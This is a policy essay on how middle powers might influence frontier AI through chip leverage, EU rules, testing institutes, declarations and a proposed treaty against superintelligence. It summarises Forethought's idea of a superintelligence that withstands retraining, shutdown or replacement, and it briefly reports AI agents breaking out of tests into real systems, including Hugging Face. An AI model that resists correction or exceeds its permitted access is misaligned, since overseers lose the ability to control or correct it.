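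South Korea would be the obvious country to join a boycott, but it depends heavily on the United States. Since 2026, Samsung and SK hynix have needed annual American licences to bring chipmaking equipment into their large factories in China (TrendForce, 2026). Seoul also relies on American troops and nuclear weapons to deter North Korea. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes South Korea's policy as aligning with Washington to build leverage, which would be hard to combine with a boycott. Japan, which relies on American protection against China, has as much to lose.

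A threat to stop deliveries entirely is therefore believable only if the United States has already withdrawn its protection or threatens something worse than a trade war. Slower deliveries, higher prices or a refusal to tighten controls on China would do less harm to both sides, and Washington would be more likely to believe threats of these measures.

### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought proposes a much more ambitious use of this leverage, in two stages. In the first, middle powers help the United States beat China while keeping as much economic and military power as they can. In the second, they use that power to make sure American superintelligence refuses to help anyone subdue them. Forethought thinks success in either stage would be enough.

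#### A credible turn to China

Forethought argues that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States, because they need an alternative if Washington denies them frontier AI, and China is the only one. It concedes that governments now discuss nothing close to this, but expects that to change as they recognise what powerful AI means for their security.

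EUV machines are the best Dutch product but the hardest to redirect to China. ASML can't build them for China if Washington cuts off the light source, and replacing that part would probably take years. The Netherlands can credibly offer China only continued servicing of its DUV machines. Even this offer will lose value as Chinese factories use more domestic tools. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese-made tools rose from 25% of the equipment in those factories in 2024 to about 35% in 2025.

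Switching to China's side would also gain a country less than it seems to. Anyone can already download good Chinese models, and Beijing has no more reason than Washington to share its best military AI with a country that has just deserted an ally. A threat to switch is hard to believe from Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, because the main military danger to each is China or a Chinese ally. Britain or the Netherlands could make a more believable threat, but would risk their place in NATO.

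#### Agreed means to disable data centres

Even a firm deal to exchange chips for access might fail once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies. Forethought suggests "kill switches" that would let the allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. It also mentions putting the data centres where they are easy to attack, such as in space. The idea resembles deterrence by sabotage (MAIM), except that the target agrees to it in advance.

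The two sides would have to define what counts as withdrawing access. If the allies had acted on the first day of the June order, they would have destroyed data centres worth tens of billions of dollars over a restriction that ended within three weeks. If they agreed to wait 30 days, Washington could cut them off for 29 days without triggering the switches. It is also hard to imagine Congress consenting, because hackers might trigger the switches and some of the data centres would be running American military systems.

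The allies couldn't test a destructive switch or rule out a secret data centre without one. A milder version would use chips that stop working unless an allied supplier renews their permission every month. The allies could then respond in proportion and restore service later. But the United States would physically hold the chips, and a superintelligence might find a way to remove the lock.

#### A superintelligence that refuses

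Forethought proposes that middle powers first demand a pause if the United States seems about to dominate the world. They would also demand that superintelligence be built to respect other countries' sovereignty. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, but its AI would not attack other countries or interfere in their affairs. In the optimistic case, the United States gives up little that it wants, and in return other countries cooperate and leave its data centres alone.

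Forethought acknowledges that a binding promise would be difficult to make. It would have to survive American attempts to retrain the system, switch it off, replace it or bomb it. The United States would have to give up military and political power to AI permanently, which Forethought admits might seem insane to Americans. Inspecting the training run would not be enough, because inspectors would also have to judge whether any combination of people and other AI systems could defeat the system that refuses. Forethought compares this to predicting "who would win this civil war".

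This protection against American domination would also increase the risk of losing control, because nobody could correct such a system if it turned out to have a dangerous flaw. Forethought expects a gradual handover, with no clear point at which people lose the power to reverse it. That might be easier to accept politically, but middle powers would not know when they were safe.

Forethought also lists ways stronger middle powers might be bad for the world. With more centres of power, war becomes more likely, competition could push countries to hand control to unsafe AI, and dangerous technologies such as bioweapons are harder to contain. Alerting governments to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner. Forethought thinks these risks must be weighed against the benefits of having more democracies and no single point of failure. It also wants middle powers to keep nuclear weapons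 that could survive a first strike, but of the countries it addresses, only Britain and France have any.

#### Using leverage before it fades

The most practical advice in Forethought's plan is for middle powers to start now with smaller demands, because they will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. They could ask to see the specifications of powerful models that the US government uses, and press for military AI that obeys international law. The United States could agree to both without giving up control of anything.

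The MATCH Act gives the Netherlands something to trade now. Washington wants ASML to stop servicing machines in China, and The Hague could agree in return for a written notice period before any cut-off of AI access and guaranteed access for Dutch cyber defenders. ASML's finance chief has said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, or about €4.6–4.9 billion on 2025 sales. China might also retaliate by restricting raw materials, and this year it threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Netherlands would risk a lot for a promise that a US president could break. But if Congress passes the act before a deal is made, ASML will probably lose the business anyway and the Netherlands will get nothing in return.

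## Setting safety standards and conditions of market access

Few countries have a company like ASML, but any government can forbid the sale of an AI model on its territory unless the developer tests it, discloses its risks and submits to audits. The country doesn't need an AI laboratory of its own to do this. Developers usually train a model once and sell it everywhere, so when they fix a flaw to satisfy one country, they often fix it for the others too. How far they will go to meet a country's conditions depends on how much they would lose by leaving its market.

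### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The chapter applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

#### Which models are covered

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes heavier duties.

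The higher threshold is no longer very high. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach it in about a month, and the chips OpenAI had in Abilene in December 2025 could reach it in little more than a day. The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus is below the threshold, at roughly 6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing a systemic risk, which it may need to do for models distilled from stronger ones.

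#### What providers must do

Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish a model openly are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

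- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

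A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to comply. Its safety chapter names four dangers that they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. A company must send the Commission a report on its model around the time of launch, and in most cases use outside evaluators as well as its own. It must send a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious security breach, such as stolen weights, and within ten days of a death.

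The Code leaves the most important choice, how much risk is acceptable, to each company, which then justifies its decision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese company. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. It must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

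#### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The provider must give them access, which can include the source code. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it.

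It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would pay at most €1.2 billion. If it made a fifth of its sales in the EU, that fine would equal 15% of a year's EU revenue, which is a substantial loss but a smaller one than losing the market.

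The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider by early December 2026, but four months is too short to conclude much from this. Its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, on Apple and Meta, came 13 months after the main duties began to apply, and its first under the Digital Services Act took more than two years. With delays this long, a frontier model may be obsolete before the Commission finishes investigating it. The Act also doesn't require companies to get the Commission's approval before a launch.

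### Testing institutes and their network

A regulator also needs people who can judge whether a test was sound. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the most testing experience outside the laboratories. It examines whether models can help with cyber attacks or chemical and biological weapons, whether users can get round the models' safeguards, and whether models act outside their instructions. If a developer cooperates, testers can also try a version with the safeguards switched off, which shows roughly what a thief could do with the model's weights.

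AISI depends on developers' cooperation because no British law obliges them to provide a model. When Anthropic left AISI out of testing in September, the institute had no legal remedy. There was still no such law on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The budget added £500 million, which has to cover testing as well as cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils.

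The announcement includes a plan for binding rules on organisations that might be attacked. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would bring data centres under the rules. Developers of frontier models would have no corresponding duty to give AISI their models.

In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, launched a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no power to inspect anyone, and its members mostly compare methods and run joint tests. In an exercise published in 2025, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. This is useful to a Kenyan ministry because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. But anyone could have downloaded those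 models, and the exercise gave Kenya no access to closed ones.

A small country can read what AISI publishes and run AISI's free testing software on the systems it buys. It will probably not see the most sensitive results, such as exactly how a model helped with a weapon, because developers and security agencies restrict them. A bilateral agreement might help, but the wording is often weak. In the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the two governments announced only an "intent to advance collaboration" between their institutes.

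Canada could make better use of AISI by recognising its evaluations in law. If Canada and Japan accepted a recent AISI evaluation as proof that a model met their conditions of sale, a laboratory that shut AISI out would lose a quick route into both markets. This would give AISI some leverage over developers even without a British law. But Canada and Japan would be relying on Britain to remain independent of the companies whose models it wants access to.

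### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Two published lists of signatories to the Paris declaration differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both name Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, but only the Canadian list includes Japan's Sakana AI, and it also names four civil-society groups. The most likely reason for most of the differences is that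 the declaration stayed open to new signatories, since the Canadian page says it was still "being updated".

The text also changed slightly. The list of matters needing immediate results includes "verification" in the Dutch copy and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian copy.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord in September, but Microsoft had not. The EU was also missing. A French government statement summarised in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) mentions representatives of the United Nations and the OECD but none of the EU, which can already fine laboratories that break its rules on testing and incident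 reporting.

#### What the signatories pledged

| Subject | Pledge | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | A common framework for evaluating models, with a focus on cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | No agreed limits and no date |
| Outside testing | Developers support qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
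| Results | Everyone publishes non-sensitive findings in a standard format and creates a public repository | The text doesn't define "sensitive" |
| Shutdown | Developers build mechanisms to stop models, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
| Incident warnings | Everyone commits to information sharing, reporting and early warning | No deadlines; signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
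| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure, confidential channels | No date |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws must clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | No commitment to pass such a law |

None of this is legally binding. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who does not object to the declaration's content but says it will never work without regulators to follow up. The French safety group CeSIA also said the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc.

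Governments that want to regulate could still use one sentence, in which the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This commitment doesn't help a government that has no such standards. But if Canada adopted some, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that Canada had no right to set them. The word "recognized" also means that Canada could adopt another country's standards instead of writing its own.

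### Joint conditions of market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. In a Project Syndicate commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only on agreed conditions, including independent audits and mandatory testing before release. They have in mind countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These governments would also share testing facilities, jointly fund safety research and run a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on an agenda, with clear red lines for frontier development, before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

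The listed economies are together at least as large as the American one. Acting jointly helps because most of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how many countries use the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes $40 million a year in each of six countries, and that one thorough test costs $100 million a year. If only one country required the test, the company would leave that country. If all six accepted the same test, the company would make $240 million, spend $100 million on the test, and stay. If each required its own test, the tests would cost $600 million and the company would leave all six. Accepting each other's test results therefore matters more than having identical laws.

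LaForge and Orr cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents, but drug regulation may be a closer one. The EU, Japan and the United States agreed on a common format for applications to sell a new drug, so a company can prepare most of its evidence once, while each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

Penalties vary widely across the six markets. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000, and Japan's 2025 law has no penalties. A common reporting form by June 2027 seems achievable, but mandatory testing in all six markets does not. Governments could start with the EU and two or three other markets, and let more join once the tests exist.

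### Whether companies would leave

Companies sometimes withhold or delay products because of regulation. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming image and text models in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for delaying its AI features in the EU, where iPhone users got them about five months after Americans. A delay that long could last for most of a frontier model's useful life.

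In other cases, companies have complied. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italy acted alone, but under an EU law that other regulators could also have applied, so OpenAI had reason to fear losing access to more than one country.

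A government's threat to refuse a model is less credible the more the country needs that model. A government that has waited months for Mythos to protect its power grid can't convincingly threaten to ban it. One solution is to let cyber defenders use a model before clearing it for public sale. The AI Act already makes a similar distinction by exempting systems used only for defence or national security, and other governments could do the same.

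EU rules have changed products elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Apple put the charging socket required by EU law into iPhones worldwide, and Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's privacy law to customers everywhere. There is less evidence of this effect for frontier AI. Most large American developers signed the Code, but many had promised to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, before the Code existed. A California law signed in September 2025 also requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents, but it has domestic origins too. The EU has probably made disclosure more regular, but nobody has yet shown that its rules made a laboratory delay or abandon a dangerous model.

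### Whether Washington would retaliate

The United States has already punished or threatened allies over their digital rules. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. In December, weeks after the European Commission fined Musk's platform X €120 million, the State Department barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, from entering the United States.

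The EU has kept its main digital laws, which suggests that size helps. A smaller country can lower the risk by asking for what American companies have already promised. Under the White House Accord, each signatory must hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Japan could require companies to share that auditor's findings as a condition of sale, which would cost them little and be hard to describe as an attack on America. Japan should apply the same condition to its own Sakana AI. World trade rules also give some protection to regulations based on international standards, and each national body that takes part in ISO, the main standards organisation, has one vote. But legal protection won't stop a president who wants to impose tariffs anyway.

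### Models that nobody sells

Conditions of sale don't obviously apply to a model that a laboratory keeps for itself. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Under its preamble, a model used only for internal processes generally doesn't count as being on the market unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But Burnham's warning about AI that builds itself concerns models used internally, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

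The gap is smaller for models that a company intends to sell. The duty to notify can begin before training ends, and companies that signed the Code must assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. A lawyer might argue that an AI system used for research to design the next commercial model is essential to a product, but no court has ruled on this. The Paris pledge on shutdown covers internal use more clearly, though nobody can enforce it.

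The EU AI Act can apply to open-weight models even when they are free, but a Chinese developer with no European staff or revenue has little reason to fear a fine. The Commission could press European cloud companies to stop offering the model, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

Governments could close more of the gap by making market access depend on how the whole company behaves. Drug regulators already inspect some foreign factories before allowing imports from them. Similarly, a coalition could require any company that sells models in its markets to report serious incidents involving its internal models as well, and to let an auditor check who can shut those models down. Washington would probably refuse to let foreign officials into American laboratories, so an auditor that both sides accept is more realistic. Even then, the auditor could not check a secret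 model without knowing it existed. A company that thought it was close to superintelligence might also decide that it no longer needed customers in countries such as Canada or Japan.

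## Choosing coalitions and international agreements

Most advice to middle powers recommends joining a coalition or agreement, because a laboratory can give up its customers in Canada far more easily than its customers in Canada, Japan and the EU together. Existing options include an AI group led by the United States, another led by China, and an appeal for international control of frontier models that about 30 governments have signed. One proposal would have middle powers ban superintelligence and enforce the ban on everyone else.

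| | Members | Entry conditions | Benefits | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 26 countries, including the United States, and the EU; Canada, Estonia and Taiwan observe | Washington must see the country as a trusted partner | A place in American-led supply chains, investment | No serious part in a "competing vision" |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 founding countries, among them Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia | A signature; Beijing advertises it as open to all | A voice in AI standards | Few in public; joining may annoy Washington |
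| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | A leader's endorsement | Influence over a possible UN institution | None in law |
| UK–Norway statement | Two | – | Shared testing, computing and defence work | None in law |
| Agreement to prevent superintelligence (proposed) | None yet | Giving up superintelligence and accepting checks | Protection from everyone else's superintelligence, if it works | Joint action against states that refuse |

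### The American and Chinese groups

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with a political declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. The US State Department runs it, and its unstated aim is to make members less dependent on China. Business Standard reports that members hope for technology partnerships and manufacturing jobs.

Membership in Pax Silica has not protected countries from American restrictions. Japan and South Korea had been members for six months when the June order cut their users off from Anthropic's models. Singapore is also a member, but the November rule made it one of the five countries where most buyers need a licence for advanced chips. The MATCH Act would force two members, the Netherlands and Japan, to give up business in China. A government should probably join Pax Silica for the contracts and negotiate access to models separately.

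The World AI Cooperation Organisation grew out of a proposal Premier Li Qiang made in Shanghai in 2025. A country doesn't need to join it to get Chinese help. The research group AidData, cited by Business Standard, has found Chinese state grants and loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. The organisation had 29 founding members, so at least 48 of those countries were not among them. Chinese open-weight models are also available to everyone. The remaining benefit of joining is a say in standards, which is worth having if companies follow them. Chinese equipment makers, which sell to much of the world, probably would, but American laboratories have little reason to.

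Kyle Chan of Brookings told Business Standard that Beijing has to court other countries, whereas Washington already has a strong network of allies. That gives "swing countries" some bargaining power, which Washington would like to reduce. The State Department says it won't trust a member that is also "substantively engaging" in projects with "a competing vision for super intelligence". "Super intelligence" here officially means AI in general, so the warning covers ordinary cooperation with China on chatbots and standards.

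### Kazakhstan's hedge

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later, he signed his country up in Shanghai as a founding member of the Chinese organisation. In September, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also endorsed the Call for Control.

Kazakhstan can do this because both superpowers want its critical minerals and cheap electricity. It also has money at stake on both sides. The Nvidia deal could bring up to $10 billion, and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging" but that her country is in a "very precarious spot".

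Kazakhstan's hedge has worked so far. The State Department issued its warning after Kazakhstan had joined both groups, and in November the country was still a signatory of Pax Silica. The word "substantively" gives both sides a way to avoid a quarrel. Kazakhstan could send officials to meetings in Shanghai without making Chinese standards compulsory at home, and Washington could decide that this isn't substantive.

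Washington can still refuse to license chips that Kazakhstan has ordered but not received. If it demands that Kazakhstan choose a side before the data centres are full, Kazakhstan will have to give in or lose most of the project. Kazakhstan would be safer taking delivery first and deepening its role in the Chinese organisation later. Indonesia, which has joined the Chinese organisation and also wants to work with both sides, has nickel and copper to offer. A country without such resources would have less protection if either superpower stopped tolerating its ties to the other.

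Governments can also hedge without joining a coalition. Saudi Arabia's Humain has a deal for Nvidia's chips and in September launched a platform built on a Chinese open model. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan to accept cheap Chinese models for lower-risk uses despite its alliance with the United States. This kind of hedging gives a country no say in any coalition's standards, but it is harder for the United States to punish because there is no formal agreement to object to.

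### After Carney's speech

In Davos in January, Mark Carney argued that a country negotiating alone with a superpower accepts what it is offered and competes with its neighbours to be the most accommodating. He proposed forming different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between the superpowers and the big cloud companies.

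Carney's speech drew an uneven response, and Canada's own exposure to US pressure shows why. Four days after the speech, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China, and Carney said he had no intention of seeking a free-trade agreement with China. Some countries whose support he needed, including Brazil, India, South Africa and Japan, were also lukewarm.

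Canada has also kept investing at home. Shortly before its autumn budget, Carney announced C$1.6 billion for the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Global News. The investment may be reasonable, but France has Mistral, Japan has Noetra and South Korea has several groups of its own. When each government backs a national company, it has less money for a joint one and more reason to want its own company to win the contracts.

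### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had more success with something less demanding. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, they published a one-page appeal. It acknowledges that AI systems have recently broken out of tests and into real computer systems, and it makes three demands, which appear in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

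1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

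Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders' appeal is not binding and names no thresholds. The appeal also does not ask anyone to slow down. Its first demand is a little odd because it asks companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, which only governments can require.

#### Who signed

The official list at launch has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It includes the Nordic and Baltic leaders and those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil are not on it. France held its own meeting seven weeks later, and five of the launch countries signed the resulting Paris declaration.

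Nine more countries had joined by late October, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the total at about 30 countries in early November.

Of the 20 countries on the launch list, eight belong to Pax Silica and two are observers. If Washington decided that a UN institution for AI was a "competing vision", those ten would have to consider how much their signatures mattered to them. Washington has probably left them alone because the appeal does not yet require anyone to give anything up.

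#### What to do next

After an online meeting of the signatories in October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that governments and companies report AI failures even when nobody is harmed, just as airlines and regulators study near misses to prevent crashes. Interested countries would start with a pilot programme and test how to share the information securely.

This pilot is modest, but it could work without either superpower. One obvious problem is that most serious incidents begin inside American laboratories, and a hospital in Oslo sees only the effects. The European Commission could help, since it signed the appeal and already has the right to receive incident reports from developers under the AI Act. The pilot could begin with a summary of those reports, as far as confidentiality rules allow.

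Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, thinks this approach addresses the wrong problem. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that politicians have lost control of companies, not of a technology. A global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

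He is right that the Commission signed an appeal for mandatory testing seven weeks after it gained the power to enforce such testing itself. But the EU's rules mostly don't cover models that companies keep for internal use, and a European court cannot easily jail an executive in San Francisco. Governments can also enforce existing laws while they negotiate new ones. His objection is strongest against governments that treat signing the appeal as a reason to wait.

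### What the United Nations can do

The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up in 2025. On the day of the appeal, the panel said current safeguards were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal and urged experts from the laboratories and the safety institutes to work with the panel. All UN member states can also take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

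Neither body can inspect a data centre. The panel can give a small country a scientific assessment that doesn't come from a laboratory or a superpower, which is useful to a Kenyan ministry with few specialists. The United States opposed even this limited role. It cast one of the two votes against the panel's 40 members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them with 117 votes in favour.

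The new institution the signatories want would meet the same resistance. The General Assembly can create it but cannot make the United States or China open their laboratories to it. Only the Security Council can impose obligations on an unwilling state, and both countries can veto its resolutions. The institution could still set standards and train inspectors, so that it would be ready if the superpowers ever wanted a neutral party to check an agreement between them.

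### Britain and Norway

Small agreements avoid some of these problems. On 12 November 2026 the British and Norwegian AI ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two countries will explore secure hosting for national computing systems and public services, and joint work on military AI between Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI. Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway will share what they know about testing and the risks of advanced systems.

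Britain lacks Norway's clean energy, and Norway lacks Britain's experienced testers. If Britain kept a substitute model running in a Norwegian data centre, it would have a backup that kept working during a power failure at home. But the statement creates no rights or obligations, contains no budget, and commits the ministers only to "explore" these ideas. How much Norway learns from British testers also depends on laboratories that shut the British institute out in September.

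### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

The 2025 paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes the most ambitious plan. Middle powers would renounce superintelligence, verify each other's compliance, use trade to press other states to join, and escalate against any state that pursues it anyway. The coalition would welcome the superpowers but start without them.

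Two draft treaties show what such an agreement might include. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban superintelligence and any activity that would "materially advance" towards it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and takes some principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

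#### Triggers

The coalition has to act before superintelligence exists, since afterwards it may be too late. The 2025 draft bans steps towards superintelligence because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to get there. But lawyers could argue for years about what "materially advance" means, so a coalition would also want a numerical limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model.

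Any limit on training computation would be hard to choose. If members chose 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk, the leading laboratories would already have exceeded it many times, and the coalition would be demanding that they return to smaller training runs. OpenAI's site in Abilene would have needed about four months to reach a limit a hundred times higher with the chips it had in December 2025, and would need about one month with its capacity of November 2026. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same computation, so members would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each reduction.

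#### Verification

Members could inspect one another's data centres, but not American or Chinese ones. Their companies do, however, know a lot about what goes into American and Chinese data centres. ASML knows where its machines are, and TSMC and the South Korean memory makers know roughly how much they ship. If these companies pooled their records under government supervision, the coalition could estimate how much computing power each superpower was adding and notice a sudden rise.

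Tracking chips through sales records would work better in the United States than in China, which makes some of its own chips and smuggles others. The records also would not show whether a data centre was serving chatbots or running AI systems that design their successors. To find that out, the coalition would need whistleblowers, intelligence or on-site inspectors.

#### Trade measures and escalation

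Under the 2025 draft, only parties to the agreement could own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. A coalition that included the chip suppliers could apply that rule by selling only to members. Countries would then have a commercial reason to join.

If a state continued development, members could start with warnings, then limit its chipmaking supplies, and then impose wider sanctions. As a last resort, they could use force, on the argument that a state about to build superintelligence threatens everyone's survival. The 2025 draft is vaguer, requiring its parties to assist, "or not impede", reasonable measures to stop development in other countries. A small country could comply by doing nothing while a stronger one acted.

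### Objections to the agreement

#### Nobody could enforce it

No middle power is going to bomb a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, and both superpowers know it. The trade measures are more believable, but a suspension of supplies would mainly slow the United States. China already does without EUV machines and officially without most of the best American chips, so the coalition has little left to withhold from it, and a suspension would look to Washington like taking China's side.

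Supporters of the plan can reply that the coalition could help without defeating a superpower, by making restraint easier for a government that is already considering it. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails, some members of Congress want a ban, and Beijing says that AI must stay under human control. If the US or Chinese government came to fear superintelligence more than it wanted it, having a treaty and trained inspectors already in place could save years.

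The agreement might help a willing superpower to stop, but it probably would not make an unwilling one stop, so it falls well short of prevention. It may still be worth having, since middle powers gain more than either superpower from joint restraint.

#### Members would defect

A superpower could pressure coalition members to leave one at a time. For example, a hypothetical country might sell $300 billion of goods a year to the United States and $50 billion to its coalition partners. A 10% American tariff could cost its exporters up to $30 billion. To make leaving equally costly, the partners would need a 60% tariff, which they would be very unlikely to impose on an ally that had just given in to threats.

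Sharing a coerced member's losses would work better than punishing that member. If ten members agreed in advance to split such losses equally, the $30 billion would come to $3 billion each. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is a start, but countries outside the EU have nothing similar. Quiet defection is harder to deal with. A government could stay in the coalition while letting a company train a forbidden model, expecting the other members not to want to know.

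#### Members would prefer their own deterrents

Joining a strict coalition requires a country to give up some of the independence it wants to protect. A government that fears domination more than an AI accident might prefer nuclear weapons to joining. North Korea built them despite being poor and isolated, and they would probably be cheaper than an AI industry that could compete with America's. They also don't depend on what coalition partners do.

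A middle power would need years to build nuclear weapons and could face sanctions or an attack before it finished. The weapons might deter an invasion by a state with superintelligence, but they would not restore a hospital's access to a model, replace lost tax revenue, or deter an AI system that nobody controls. South Korea, which worries about its neighbours, may still decide that deterring an invasion is reason enough to build them. A coalition that offered its members no military protection would have little appeal to South Korea.

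### What makes a coalition hold

Middle powers have established an arms-control treaty without the superpowers before. Canada started the negotiations that led to a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still achieved a great deal, because most of its members had little use for the mines and international trade in them almost ended.

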